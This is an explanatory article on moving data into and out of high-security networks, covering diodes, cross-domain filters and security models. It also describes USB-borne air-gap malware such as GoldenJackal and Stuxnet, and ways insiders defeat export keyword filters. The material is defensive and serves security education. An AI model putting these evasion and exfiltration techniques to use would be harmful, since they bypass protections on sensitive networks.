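# Moving data into and out of high-security networks: how the risks differ by direction

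## What are low-to-high and high-to-low transfers, and why does the main risk change with direction?

Owners of high-security networks keep them separate from the internet and everyday office systems because a leak or a break-in would do severe harm. Military and intelligence services run such networks, as do some industrial plants and financial firms. Complete isolation is seldom practical, because software needs patches, analysts need material from outside, and the people who act on the analysts' conclusions often work on ordinary computers. Data therefore has to cross the boundary, and the main risk depends on which way it goes. Incoming data can carry malicious software, while outgoing data can disclose secrets.

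### An office network and a Secret network

A ministry might have an office network for email, the web and routine papers, and a Secret network for intelligence reports, which only people with a Secret clearance may log in to. Each is a security domain, meaning a system or network that one organisation runs under one security policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of Australia's signals intelligence agency, uses a similar example in its *Introduction to Cross Domain Solutions* (2018), with an OFFICIAL network beside a SECRET one. Classification is only one part of the policy that defines a domain. The centre counts the SECRET networks of two organisations as separate domains, and even two SECRET networks within one organisation if one of them is for Australian eyes only.

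The more sensitive of two connected domains is called the high side, and the other is the low side. Here, the Secret network is the high side and the office network is the low side. The terms are relative, so the office network would be the high side in a connection to the internet. When two domains have the same classification, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) advises owners to treat their own domain as the high side and everything that connects to it as the low side.

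Import, or low-to-high transfer, moves data from the low side to the high side. Export, or high-to-low transfer, moves it the other way. Both words describe the transfer from the high side's point of view. For example, an analyst at the ministry imports a public shipping register when she brings it onto the Secret network, and exports a finished assessment when she sends it to a colleague on the office network.

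An air gap physically separates the two networks, so data crosses only on carried media or through a controlled device. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that carrying a USB stick from one machine to the other bridges the gap, because the stick makes a temporary logical connection between the two systems. Unless the organisation adds its own controls, that connection has no content filters, detailed audit records or checks on where the data came from. Attackers and malicious insiders have used removable media to cross air gaps in publicly known cases.

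The more controlled way to move data between two security domains is a cross-domain solution. This is an assured system, meaning that its builders designed and tested it for one particular use, to a standard that justifies a high level of trust. It blocks everything by default and lets through only data that meets rules set by its owners. Where traffic has to go both ways, each direction gets its own path and filters, since the filters check for different things. *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), makes separate upward and downward paths compulsory for SECRET networks, each with its own one-way device and physical equipment. It also forbids any gateway that lets data flow directly from a SECRET network to an UNCLASSIFIED one. A New Zealand ministry could therefore export directly from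 a SECRET network to its office network only if the office network had a marking above UNCLASSIFIED.

*Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats "cross domain" as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows, which no single appliance can do. The word "solution" can mislead because it suggests a product to buy and install, a view the NCSC has moved away from. *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, from the policy news site Digital Watch, describes the new scheme as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in the data step by step. The NCSC is also retiring its older design patterns for import and export and will replace them over time.

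A data diode is a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one from about $70 worth of fibre-optic parts, while commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000. Their diode uses two converters that turn network signals into light. A fibre connects the first converter's transmit port to the second's receive port, and tape covers the second's transmit port. A firewall can also have rules that allow only one-way traffic, but an attacker who finds a flaw in its software can change them. Software can't make a diode send data back because there is no fibre to carry it. Transfers through a diode are less reliable, however, because the receiver can't ask for a lost packet again. With netcat, a common transfer program, only 93.89% of the transfers in Story and den Besten's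 tests succeeded. A diode also doesn't check content, so a malicious file passes through as easily as a harmless one.

### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers distinguish several meanings of "secure". Sandhu's 1993 survey, *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains them with a payroll system. In this example, confidentiality means preventing an employee from learning the boss's salary, integrity means preventing employees from raising their own salaries, and availability means ensuring that everyone gets paid on time.

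When data leaves the ministry's Secret network, the main risk is to confidentiality. A secret may reach people without a clearance by accident (spillage), or someone may deliberately remove it without authority (exfiltration). When data enters, the main risk is to the network's integrity, and often to its availability as well. A file from outside may install an implant, which is malicious code or hardware that stays in a system to act later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre divides its basic threats in the same way and includes both careless and hostile acts in each direction. It adds that attackers may send malware in to get secrets out.

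### Two sets of rules that leave no traffic

In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out rules that would guarantee each property. The rules concern programs and files inside one computer, but they also apply to two networks if you treat each network as a level.

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, laid the mathematical groundwork for confidentiality, with precise notions of "security" and "compromise". Many versions of their model have followed. In Sandhu's compact one, every file o has a confidentiality label λ(o) and every running program s has a label λ(s), which may not exceed the clearance of the person who runs it. Ordinary file permissions still apply. On top of them come two conditions:

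- No read up: s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- No write down: s may write to o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The reason for the ban on writing down is less obvious than the reason for the ban on reading up. The rule exists because people can be vetted more easily than the programs they run. Sandhu explains it with an example. Tom has a secret file and lets his trusted colleague Dick read it. Dick uses a text editor that he got from Harry, who has no clearance. The editor works normally, but it also copies Tom's file into a new file that Harry has permission to read. Dick is honest and doesn't notice. The no-write-down rule prevents this leak because the editor, while running at Secret level, can only create files labelled Secret or higher, which Harry's programs cannot read. Dick can still write unclassified letters, as people with a Secret clearance do every day, by logging in at the unclassified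 level, where the editor has no access to Tom's file.

Neither condition stops a low-level program from writing upward. A program at office level could overwrite a Secret file that it is unable to read, and Bell and LaPadula's rules would permit it. Biba's rules deal with that kind of damage. They use an integrity label, ω, which expresses how far one can rely on a program or a file, and they turn the inequalities round:

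- No read down: s may read o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- No write up: s may write to o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

Reading down is banned because a reliable program that takes in unreliable data may act on it and produce unreliable output.

The ministry wants the contents of the Secret network to stay secret and to be sound, so the Secret network gets the high label on both scales and the office network gets the low one. Data could then move between them in four ways.

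| Action | Transfer | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program on the Secret network reads an office file | Import | Permits | Forbids (read down) |
| A program on the office network writes to a Secret file | Import | Permits | Forbids (write up) |
| A program on the office network reads a Secret file | Export | Forbids (read up) | Permits |
| A program on the Secret network writes to an office file | Export | Forbids (write down) | Permits |

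Every action breaks one of the rules, so nothing can move between levels. If a single label serves both purposes, a program can read a file only if the program's label is at least as high as the file's and also at most as high, so the two labels must be equal. The same holds for writing. Sandhu calls the result a trivial policy.

A ministry that wants any traffic must therefore deliberately break a rule. An import is a controlled exception to Biba's rules, which protect integrity, and an export is a controlled exception to Bell and LaPadula's, which protect confidentiality. The main risk changes with direction because each kind of transfer suspends one of these protections and leaves the other in place.

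Separate labels for confidentiality and integrity partly solve the problem. A software update that anyone may read but nobody can alter undetected has low confidentiality and high integrity, so it may enter the Secret network without breaking either set of rules. An audit log can have the opposite labels, high confidentiality and low integrity. In a design by Lipner that Sandhu describes, every program may add entries to the log, but only system managers may read it. Most of what the ministry wants to move doesn't fit either pattern. A report from the web is low on both scales and an intelligence assessment is high on both, so neither can cross until somebody changes a label. Checking an import amounts to deciding that the data deserves a higher integrity label than its source, and approving an export amounts to deciding that the data can bear a lower confidentiality label. Sandhu gives the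 example of a policy under which high-side information may reach the low side only through a process that sanitises it. He notes that designers usually handle such flows as exceptions outside the model. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the process sanitises the data.

A diode enforces only one set of rules in hardware, either those for confidentiality or those for integrity. A diode that points into the Secret network protects confidentiality but does nothing for integrity. As Story and den Besten explain, if no information can leave a system, its secrets are safe even after an attacker has taken the system over. A diode that points out of the network protects integrity, because less trustworthy systems cannot corrupt a system that receives nothing from them, but it does nothing for confidentiality. Both guarantees hold only if there is no other path. They do not cover a USB stick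 in someone's pocket or a covert channel, which is a path that the system was not designed to use for carrying information.

### The case for treating exports as the graver risk

Rules for secret networks require a responsible person to approve whatever goes out, although the two exceptions mirror each other in principle. The GCSB requires that a "trusted source", a member of staff with delegated authority, authorise all data that leaves a domain at Confidential level or above, and that the agency log all of it. For manual exports from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) calls for additional assurance, such as a keyword search through all the text. Data that fails a check is quarantined until someone has reviewed it. The arguments for this caution are that nobody can undo a disclosure and that software can recognise many harmful files but can seldom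 tell whether information is secret.

The first difference is whether the harm can be reversed. If an officer at the ministry sends the office network a report that names an informant, the harm cannot be undone once an unauthorised person has read it there, because deleting the file will not make the reader forget the name. The report may also have travelled further by then, since the office network has connections of its own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a spill can spread beyond the domain where it lands. The security vendor Logiq similarly says that exported information may reach a wider audience, have less protection and become harder to recall.

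Suppose the officer imports an infected document. It does no damage until a program with the flaw the attack depends on opens it and the malicious code runs. The defenders can intervene at each step. They can sanitize the file on the way in or patch the program, and if they notice the infection later, they can wipe the machine and restore it from a clean copy.

This argument is good about the moment of transfer but weaker about what follows, because malware can't be removed until someone finds it. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a guide to connecting industrial control systems from the NCSC and its partner agencies, describes attackers who exploit badly configured devices and outdated firmware to "maintain persistence and evade detection". The guide doesn't say how long that can last, and it cites no case of it. But nothing about the method sets a limit,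 and an implant in the firmware of a device that nobody inspects could stay there for years. During that time the owners would go on trusting a network that somebody else partly controls. Attackers may also corrupt the audit logs that might reveal them, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

Cleaning a machine also does not reverse what the malware did while it ran. Sandhu's military example of an integrity failure is an enemy who alters a missile's target coordinates. Finding the malicious code after the launch no longer helps. Secrets also differ in how long they matter. The ministry can change a leaked password within the hour, and a convoy's route matters little once the convoy has arrived, but an informant's name may stay dangerous for life. Leaked knowledge cannot be taken back, but the harm is only sometimes permanent. The argument that disclosure is permanent therefore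 shows that an export leaves less time to correct a mistake, but not that every leak is worse than every infection. A hidden implant on the Secret network would probably do more damage than the loss of most single documents.

The second argument is that software can handle more of the import risk than the export risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends converting imported files into another format, which keeps the business information but replaces the underlying bytes. A text document might become a plain image of its pages. Malicious code usually sits in the bytes, in a malformed table or embedded script, so conversion tends to destroy it or leave it inert even if no scanner has seen it before. No comparable technique exists for exports, because the risk there lies in the document's meaning. An assessment that names an informant still names him after conversion to an image.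 Conversion can usefully remove hidden comments and metadata from exports, but, as Logiq notes, a technically clean file can still be one that nobody should release. Somebody has to know that the name belongs to an informant, which is why the Australian centre requires people who approve releases to be knowledgeable about the information they contain.

However, some exports are easy for a machine to check, and some imports carry attacks that machines miss. A military message in a fixed format can include a classification field, so the cross-domain solution only has to compare that field with what the destination may hold. The person or system that filled in the field must still have done so correctly. For imports, virus signatures describe malware that has already been catalogued, but the NCSC tells organisations in this sector to expect attackers who can develop or obtain attacks on unknown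 flaws. Story and den Besten add that artificial intelligence is speeding up the discovery of such flaws, which may expose more organisations to these attacks.

An attacker can target the software that inspects a file. The NCSC therefore does not accept a design as "cross domain" if a diode brings in untrusted content and software on the trusted side then makes it safe. It expects hardware to at least verify the structure of the content, so that a flaw in the software is harder to reach. Converting a file to another format also cannot reveal false information in a well-formed report.

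The second argument therefore rests on a difference of degree. Import checks can rely more on form, which machines are good at checking, while export decisions rely more on meaning. The difference shrinks as files get more complex because, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the risks of leaking data and importing malware both rise with complexity.

### Where the order reverses

The explanation so far assumes that the high side exists to keep secrets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that the terms "high side" and "low side" fit best where confidentiality matters most, and that sensitivity and trust may not go together in the same way in critical infrastructure.

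Operational technology, the computers that run physical processes such as power generation or water treatment, is the clearest case. Britain's NCSC led the work on a January 2026 guide to connecting these systems, and its American partners were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The agencies are concerned about physical injury, environmental damage and the loss of essential services. A false command to a turbine can cause these harms, but a stolen temperature reading seldom does.

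The NCSC therefore wants every connection to start from inside the plant's network, so that no port is open to the outside. Where possible, it wants one-way links that carry data only outward, and for high-risk sites it suggests considering hardware enforcement, such as a data diode. In a typical arrangement, the plant stores measurements over time in a database called a historian. A one-way link copies the data to a second historian in a buffer zone between the plant and the office, and office systems query that copy. Managers can see how the turbines are running but can't use the link to control them. During an attack on the company's other systems, the plant can cut its remaining connections and leave a diode link running, because attackers can't send anything into the plant through it.

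A diode pointing inward protected the secrets on the ministry's network, and exports were the exception that needed a responsible person. At the plant, the diode points outward and imports are the exception. Some imports are still necessary, because control equipment needs software updates and suppliers need access for repairs. The NCSC recommends that suppliers connect to an intermediary in the buffer zone, never directly to the equipment, and it asks for a written business case and a senior risk owner for any new connection. The irreversible harms at a plant, such as an explosion or a poisoned water supply, also come from what goes in rather than what goes out.

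Story and den Besten report that military and intelligence agencies use diodes to stop secrets from leaving their networks, while nuclear power plants use them to block outside interference. American regulations for nuclear plants often mention diodes. Adoption has been lower elsewhere, which an industry report cited by Story and den Besten attributes to the devices' reputation for complexity and cost.

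According to the NCSC, industrial operators commonly put the availability of their communications ahead of confidentiality and integrity, because the process has to keep running. The NCSC asks them to weigh all three and accepts that the order may differ between connections. Between sensors and controllers, it stresses integrity and authentication, so that an attacker cannot insert false traffic. Where traffic crosses the plant's boundary, it stresses encryption, because an eavesdropper could learn from the data how to disrupt the process. Even a network that favours outward flow can therefore be harmed by the data it sends out.

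In some systems, neither confidentiality nor integrity is clearly more important. In Sandhu's missile example, an enemy who learns the coordinates can evacuate the target area, and an enemy who alters them can send the missile somewhere else. The owner of such a system cannot deal with both risks by choosing which way to point a diode, and has to guard both directions with equal care.

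## What can go wrong when data enters a more sensitive network, and how is it checked?

An attacker who cannot connect to a Secret network has to get code into something the network's staff will bring in. In a typical attack, a hostile file gets past the boundary checks, a program inside the network opens it, and the attacker's code starts to run. At first the code usually has only the rights of the person who opened the file. It then sets itself to run each time the computer starts, for example by registering as a Windows service. It is now an implant, and the attacker no longer needs the original file.

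### Four ways in

Some malicious files misuse features that work as designed. An Office document can contain macros, which are small programs that automate tasks, and a PDF can contain JavaScript. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), warns that malware scanners do not always detect scripts and macros hidden in documents and images. CSE's *Data transfer and upload protection* (2022) also notes that an attacker can easily fake a file's type. For example, a program can be given a name that ends in ".pdf".

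Other files contain no script and exploit a flaw in the program that reads them. In a buffer overflow, the program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an item such as a title, and the file supplies one that is too long to fit. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can write it so that the computer runs it as instructions. Any software that reads the file can have such a flaw, including the preview window and the virus scanner.

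An attacker who tampers with a software update doesn't need a trick to make the code run, because staff install the update themselves, often with administrator rights. The tampering may happen at the supplier, in transit, or on the office computer that downloads the update. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists routine maintenance and patching among the risks to an air-gapped network. But refusing updates would leave the flaws they repair unfixed.

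Infected removable media can bring in any of these things alongside a harmless file. For example, an officer copies a clean report onto a USB stick, and malware on the office computer adds its own files. If the officer checks only the report, the check will miss the added files.

### What attackers have done

In 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread through classified and unclassified US military networks. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the breach began when an infected flash drive was inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The Pentagon banned flash drives for a time.

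Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread partly through a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, which let its code run as soon as someone viewed the contents of a USB drive. Some of its components also had valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two hardware companies. According to SecurityWeek, Stuxnet also collected information about engineering projects made with Siemens software on the machines it infected.

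The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks for attacking air-gapped networks that were publicly known at the time, some built 15 years apart. All 17 were designed for some form of espionage and used USB drives to move data in and out. SecurityWeek reported that they also all targeted Windows, and that most relied on malicious shortcuts or on files that Windows runs automatically when someone plugs in a drive.

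Every framework in ESET's study could spy, partly because of what the study counted. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) defines a framework as malware that sets up a hidden offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker, which excludes malware that only enters and destroys. The study also covers only attacks that somebody found and published, and a government that discovered a tampered update on a secret network might well keep quiet about it. The findings therefore show that USB drives are a proven route, but they don't show that other routes are safe or measure how well the filters in a cross-domain solution work.

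The timing of discoveries may reflect when researchers were looking more than when attackers were active. The framework USBStealer, for example, existed by 2005 but was not publicly described until 2014. Four of the 17 frameworks came to light in the first half of 2020, but this may not be the proof of growing interest in isolated systems that SecurityWeek took it to be.

A later case shows in detail how a drive can carry an attack into a more sensitive network. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes GoldenJackal, a group that attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019 and a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024, using a different set of tools for each. ESET does not attribute the group to any particular state.

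At the embassy, the known part of the attack started on an internet-connected computer that the group already controlled. When someone plugged in a USB drive, a worm copied itself and a program ESET calls GoldenDealer onto the drive. The worm probably hid the most recently changed folder on the drive, took its name and displayed a folder icon. Someone who then plugged the drive into an isolated computer and clicked on what looked like their own folder would start the malware there. GoldenDealer wrote a description of the isolated computer to the drive. When the drive was plugged back into the connected computer, GoldenDealer sent the description to the attackers' server and received programs to run. The next time the drive was plugged into the isolated computer, GoldenDealer started those programs without anyone clicking on them.

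GoldenDealer also marked drives to identify those that staff were carrying across the gap. In the drive's boot record, it changed the first O in the word BOOTMGR to a zero when the drive was in a connected computer, and the second O when it was in an isolated one. It exchanged files only through drives that had both marks.

ESET had to reconstruct parts of this account. It could not establish how the group first got into the connected computers. It never saw the worm, so it inferred the worm's behaviour from a similar tool that the group used later. It did not find the component that must have copied files from the isolated computers to the drive, but it did observe the tool that took files from the drive on the connected side and sent them out. No description of the embassy tools appeared for five years.

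Attackers are still developing this method. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, analyses tools that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a North Korea-backed group. One of them hides the files on a USB drive and replaces them with shortcuts of the same names. Clicking a shortcut starts a renamed but genuine copy of the interpreter for the Ruby programming language, which automatically loads the attackers' script. A scanner that checks only the interpreter would find legitimate software. Park names no isolated network that the tools have breached, so the analysis is evidence of what the group is trying to do, but not of how often it succeeds.

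Ordinary criminals also use USB drives. Law enforcement seized the infrastructure of the USB worm Retadup in 2019, but the worm is spreading malware again, according to Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026).

ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports wherever possible, sanitising every drive before it goes into an isolated system, and preventing programs from running directly off a drive. The last measure would probably have stopped GoldenDealer from first running at the embassy, since that seems to have depended on someone clicking a file on the drive. It would have helped less afterwards, because GoldenDealer copied new programs to the computer's own disk before running them.

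### A PDF report on its way in

Suppose an analyst at the ministry wants to bring a research institute's PDF report on port traffic onto the Secret network through a cross-domain solution. *Gateways* (2026), a chapter of the Australian government's security manual, covers most of the filters the file would meet. The manual comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The chapter doesn't set a fixed order for the filters, but much of the order follows from what each one needs.

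**Unpacking.** The institute has sent the report in an encrypted ZIP archive. Filters can't inspect encrypted content, so the system decrypts the archive and unpacks it first. An attacker can build a small archive that expands until the filter runs out of memory or disk space, so the filter stops if the archive exceeds set limits.

The file type filter compares a file's extension with its header, the opening bytes that identify its real format, and checks that the organisation allows that type. This stops a program renamed "report.pdf" but doesn't detect a malicious script inside a real PDF.

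Antivirus software looks for known malicious code, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants several engines from different makers to scan each file. The engines' misses are not independent, since an attack that nobody has catalogued may well escape all of them. Three engines that each missed one malicious file in ten would therefore let through more than the one in a thousand expected if their misses were independent.

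If the import is a program, the system gives it a trial run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and looks for suspicious behaviour such as network traffic or changed settings. The Australian rule covers only executable files, so it does not apply to the PDF. A sandbox can also miss code that waits for particular conditions. GoldenDealer, for instance, would not have passed any files to a drive unless the sandbox had a USB drive with both of its marks.

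In a **format check**, the filter tests whether the file follows the PDF specification. Malformed parts are a warning sign because attacks on flawed PDF readers often depend on them. The check misses hostile content that follows the specification. For example, the specification permits JavaScript, so a malicious script can pass.

**Signature.** If the institute signed the report, the system verifies the signature to check whether anyone has altered the file since. It must do this before the next step, because any change to the file's bytes invalidates the signature. A valid signature doesn't protect against an attacker who tampered with the file before the institute signed it or who, as with Stuxnet, stole a signing key.

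**Rebuilding.** The system can remove only the JavaScript from the PDF, but an attack hidden in a font or an image might survive. A more thorough method, content disarm and reconstruction, takes the file apart, discards everything that doesn't belong in a PDF, and builds a new file from what remains. The most drastic option is to convert the report to a much simpler format, such as plain text, which gives an attacker very little to exploit, but the analyst loses the maps and charts.

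Uncompressed images would preserve the pages, but the file would be much larger and the analyst could no longer search its text. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is about 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 high. At three bytes per pixel, each page would take up about 6.5 megabytes, so a 40-page report would grow to about 260 megabytes.

A **schema check** compares a file with a schema, an exact description of what the system expects to receive. For the page images, the schema could fix the width, the height and the number of bytes per pixel. The checker then only has to confirm that the file has a header of the right form followed by exactly 6,524,880 bytes of pixel data. It doesn't have to interpret the picture, because any pixel value is a valid colour.

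This check also guards against failures in the rebuilding step, where a hostile PDF might take over the converter that reads it. A separate checker that accepts only very simple files would reject most of what a hijacked converter could produce, and it is so simple that there is little in it to attack. It can't detect a coded message in the pixels meant for an implant already inside the network.

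Computers exchange data under protocols, which are rules for setting up a connection and dividing the data into packets. In a **protocol break**, the cross-domain solution ends the incoming connection, extracts the content and sends it on in new packets, often under a different protocol and through a data diode. Malformed packets from outside therefore never reach the Secret network. The break does not affect anything inside the file.

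If a filter finds the report malicious or cannot inspect it, the system blocks it. If the report is only suspicious, perhaps because it contains a script, the system quarantines it until someone reviews it and decides whether to let it through. Quarantine protects the network only from files that have failed a check. It also depends on the reviewer, who may be under pressure from an analyst waiting for the report.

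Software cannot go through all of these steps, because a program converted to text or images would no longer run. The ministry therefore has to let an update in with its code intact and rely on scanning, the sandbox and the signature. A well-prepared attacker may get past all three. The same problem affects code that enters an isolated AI training environment.

### The Australian and New Zealand rules

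The Australian rules depend on how the data travels. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) sets a few rules for imports that staff carry by hand, while gateways and cross-domain solutions must also apply the content filters just described. In New Zealand, the GCSB's *Data Transfers* (2025) sets the same basic rules for removable media and gateways, and the GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025) adds more for gateways.

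| Rule for imports | Australia, by hand | Australia, gateway or cross-domain solution | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for malicious and active content | Yes | Yes, with several antivirus engines | Must |
| Check the format | Not listed | Yes | Must, from Confidential upwards |
| Convert to another format | Not listed | Yes, though some file types do not benefit | Should, at gateways, from Confidential upwards |
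| Deal with files that fail | Quarantine until reviewed | Block if malicious or impossible to inspect, quarantine if suspicious | No separate rule for imports |
| Check the transfer logs | Monthly, in full for SECRET and TOP SECRET | Monthly, in full for SECRET and TOP SECRET | Monthly at gateways, in full or in part, from Confidential upwards |

From Confidential upwards, the GCSB also requires agencies to look for unexpected attachments or embedded objects and to monitor for unusual patterns of use. The log checks also help detect unusual use. The Australian Signals Directorate says a log should ideally record who authorised a transfer, what was moved, from where to where, when, how and why. A reviewer could then notice, for example, that one account has started importing files at night.

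The Australian list of checks is shortest for transfers by hand, although all 17 frameworks in ESET's comparison used USB drives. Separate Australian guidelines on removable media add requirements, but the transfer rules alone would let an officer carry in a PDF after a scan, with no format check or conversion. New Zealand's rules require the format check for USB sticks as well.

Neither country's rules require a designated person to approve each import in advance, though both require this for exports from classified systems. The user who makes the transfer is accountable for it, and software does most of the checking. This is reasonable for documents, because software can simplify them before they enter, but it is harder to defend for programs, which software checks least effectively.

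### From hand-burned discs to an automated route

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides computer services to the American military, has two "software factories", shared environments where developers build and test programs. One is unclassified and the other is classified. For years, staff moved data between them by burning it onto CDs and carrying them across. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) announced that DISA had approved an automated route through a cross-domain solution from Amazon Web Services.

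Mohseni says the new process is faster and expects people in the field to get information sooner, but gives no transfer times. Faster transfers could also improve security. Once a supplier releases a patch, attackers can study it to identify the flaw it fixes, and they can use that flaw against the classified side until the disc carrying the patch arrives. People who find the official process slow may also look for a way round it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that users may try to move data across an air gap in an uncontrolled way.

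Discs have advantages too, because a disc connects the two sides only while it is in the drive, and a write-once disc that stays on the classified side carries nothing back. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that temporary connections leave attackers less to target. A permanent connection can have the filters and records that hand-carried media often lack, but the centre thinks a connection without them is likely to undermine the benefits of the air gap. Whether DISA's new route is safer than the discs therefore depends on its filters, which Mohseni does not describe.

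Even with good filters, faster transfers would leave less time to discover a tampered package before it crosses. Suppose an attacker tampers with a software package on the unclassified side, and the developers discover it three days later. If staff burn a disc once a week, there is a fair chance that the package has not yet crossed. An automated route may have delivered it within minutes, with a valid signature, to every team that uses the package. DISA could reduce this risk by holding routine packages for a few days and sending only urgent security fixes immediately, but it would lose some of the speed it built the route to gain.

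## What can go wrong when data leaves a more sensitive network?

Someone may send data out of the high side by accident (spillage) or on purpose (exfiltration). The file and route may be the same in both cases, but intent determines how the person deals with the checks. An officer who attaches the wrong report does nothing to disguise it, while a thief expects the checks and prepares the data to pass them.

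For example, a keyword filter might block every outgoing file that contains the word SECRET. It would probably stop the careless officer, but a thief could delete the marking, translate the text, or shrink a picture of the page and paste it into a harmless document. *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists these methods. Encryption also easily defeats monitoring for particular strings of text, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against data exfiltration threats* (2023). The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that keyword filters alone will not stop deliberate theft.

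Controls aimed at thieves can miss accidental spills. They flag large downloads, activity at odd hours or forbidden devices, but a spill often involves none of these because an authorised person sends the wrong thing by an approved route. Stricter controls can even cause accidents. The National Cyber Security Centre says most insider breaches are not malicious and result from staff doing jobs that restrictive security can make harder than necessary. Some staff find a workaround, which may have fewer checks than the official route.

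### Wrong markings and wrong destinations

Many of the best-documented spills come from ordinary office systems. The Cabinet Office's *Information Security Review 2023 Final Report* (2025) covers about ten British leaks, mostly of personal data. A small team of officials completed the review in three weeks, mainly from public sources, and had no time to consult every organisation involved. They found no single cause, but staff acted in good faith in almost all the cases. The review can't show how often exports spill from a classified network, which should have more checks than these offices had. But people on classified networks also use spreadsheets, emails and redacted documents, and can make the same mistakes with them.

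One simple mistake is to mark data wrongly. If someone pastes a Secret paragraph into a document marked OFFICIAL, an automatic check of the marking will let the document pass. Discs and drives can also lack markings. At the trial of Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst who leaked classified files, a witness from the same intelligence unit testified that staff burned classified information onto CDs and did not always mark them properly, but did not know why (transcript published by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, 2013).

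A correctly marked file can still go to the wrong place. In 2020 an employee of Public Health Wales published a file to the public server instead of the restricted one. For 20 hours, anyone could look up details of 18,105 people who had tested positive for coronavirus. Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated a small number of emails that had gone to Mali's .ml internet domain instead of the American military's .mil. Some contained research on hypersonic missiles. An isolated network would have stopped those emails because it has no route to Mali, but it would not stop an officer from choosing the wrong file for an approved export.

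### Hidden content

On 8 August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet. One of its worksheets held the surname, initials, rank, location and other details of everyone who worked for the force, about 10,000 people. The spreadsheet was a routine download from a personnel database, and the staff who checked it missed that worksheet. The spreadsheet stayed on a public website for up to three hours. The chief constable later said the force was confident that dissident republicans, who have long targeted police officers, had obtained the data. A senior officer estimated the cost of the breach at £174 million to £217 million.

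A similar mistake had already endangered people in February 2022, when an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet outside authorised government systems. It contained data on 18,714 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, according to Civil Service World's *‘Serious departmental error’: MoD official's Afghan data breach revealed*. Many had worked with British forces and feared reprisals from the Taliban. In *Explaining our approach to the MoD data breach* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, accepts that the official needed to share the intended list of names to protect lives. The rest of the data was in a hidden tab. The ministry's guidance at the time mentioned the need to remove hidden data, according to the BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak*.

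*How to Publish Information Safely*, a British government checklist, lists other places to look besides hidden tabs: hidden rows and columns, comments, presenter notes, white text on a white background, and version history, which can preserve deleted sentences. Metadata, the information a program stores about a file, may include the author's name or where someone took a photograph. A pivot table, which summarises a larger set of records, may contain a copy of those records.

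One item on the checklist is whether a file is larger than its visible contents would explain. A table of staff totals might need a few kilobytes, while a hidden sheet with 10,000 rows, nine columns and about ten characters in each cell would add roughly 900 kilobytes before compression. This check is much less likely to reveal a single hidden comment that names an informant, because the comment would add very little to the file's size.

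Redaction can fail in a similar way. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions blacked out personal details in child maintenance appeals. The redactions looked correct on screen, but the details reappeared when colleagues printed the documents, because the redaction software was incompatible with the appeals system. One person's address went to a former partner with a history of domestic violence. The department had not tested the two systems together because the software already worked elsewhere in the organisation.

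The Cabinet Office recommends converting spreadsheets to CSV, a plain-text format that stores one table and has no hidden features. Someone still needs to check the table before it is released. In 2019 the Cabinet Office itself published a CSV file listing people due to receive honours and some of their home addresses. Its new computer system put the addresses into every version it generated. Under time pressure, staff edited the file instead of fixing the system, so the addresses returned in the next version. The team had no written procedure for approving files with personal data before publication.

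### Two harmless files that reveal a secret

Combining two files, known as aggregation, can reveal a secret that neither contains. Suppose the ministry with the Secret network exports two files. The first, for auditors, lists official flights without names, by date and destination, including trips to a port city on 4 March, 11 June and 2 September. The second, for the press office, lists drug seizures at sea, including those by customs officers on ships from that port on 7 March, 14 June and 5 September. Anyone with both files can see that each of these seizures came three days after an official flight to the port.

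Each seizure came three days after a visit. A smuggler who has both files can infer that somebody at the port meets the ministry's officers and tells them which ships to search. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three-day periods after the three visits cover nine days of the year, so a seizure on a random day has a 9 in 365 chance of falling in one of them, and the chance that all three would is (9/365)³, or about 1 in 67,000. The smuggler now has a reason to watch who meets the next visitors.

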